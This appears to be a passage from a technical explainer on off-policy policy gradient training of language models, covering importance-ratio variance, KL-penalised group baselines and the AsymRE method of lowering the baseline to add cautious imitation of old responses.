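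In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which updates keep a model at the optimal policy once it has reached it. For a broad class of updates, they find only two ways to do this. One is to weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so its variance typically grows exponentially with response length.

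The other possibility uses the KL penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model. For the optimal policy, the reward minus β log(π/π_ref) equals β log Z(x), from the section on per-state offsets, for every response to a prompt. If the baseline is the group's average of this penalised reward, every response has zero advantage, whichever policy wrote it, and the update stops. The argument requires deterministic transitions, so it applies to a model that only adds tokens to its own text but not to a conversation with unpredictable replies.

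Some developers deliberately set the baseline a little below the group's average, a method called AsymRE. If 20% of the responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are normally 0.8 and −0.2. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to 0.9 and −0.1, which halves the push away from failures. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general formula for such rewards, but with the opposite sign, so a positive shift there puts more weight on failures.)

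*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is the same as adding a term that makes the model imitate the old responses. In the example with A and B, lowering b by 0.1 changes the average update by −0.04, towards the option more common in the data.

Cao and colleagues prove that this imitation helps by making the model cautious. With the group average as the baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model might learn. With a slightly lower baseline, the model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Lowering the baseline has the same effect as adding a constant to every reward while keeping the baseline fixed, so this result agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that positive shifts help when an agent learns from recorded data.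 The shift has to be small because it also moves the model away from the optimal policy. In the proof, the shift is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.
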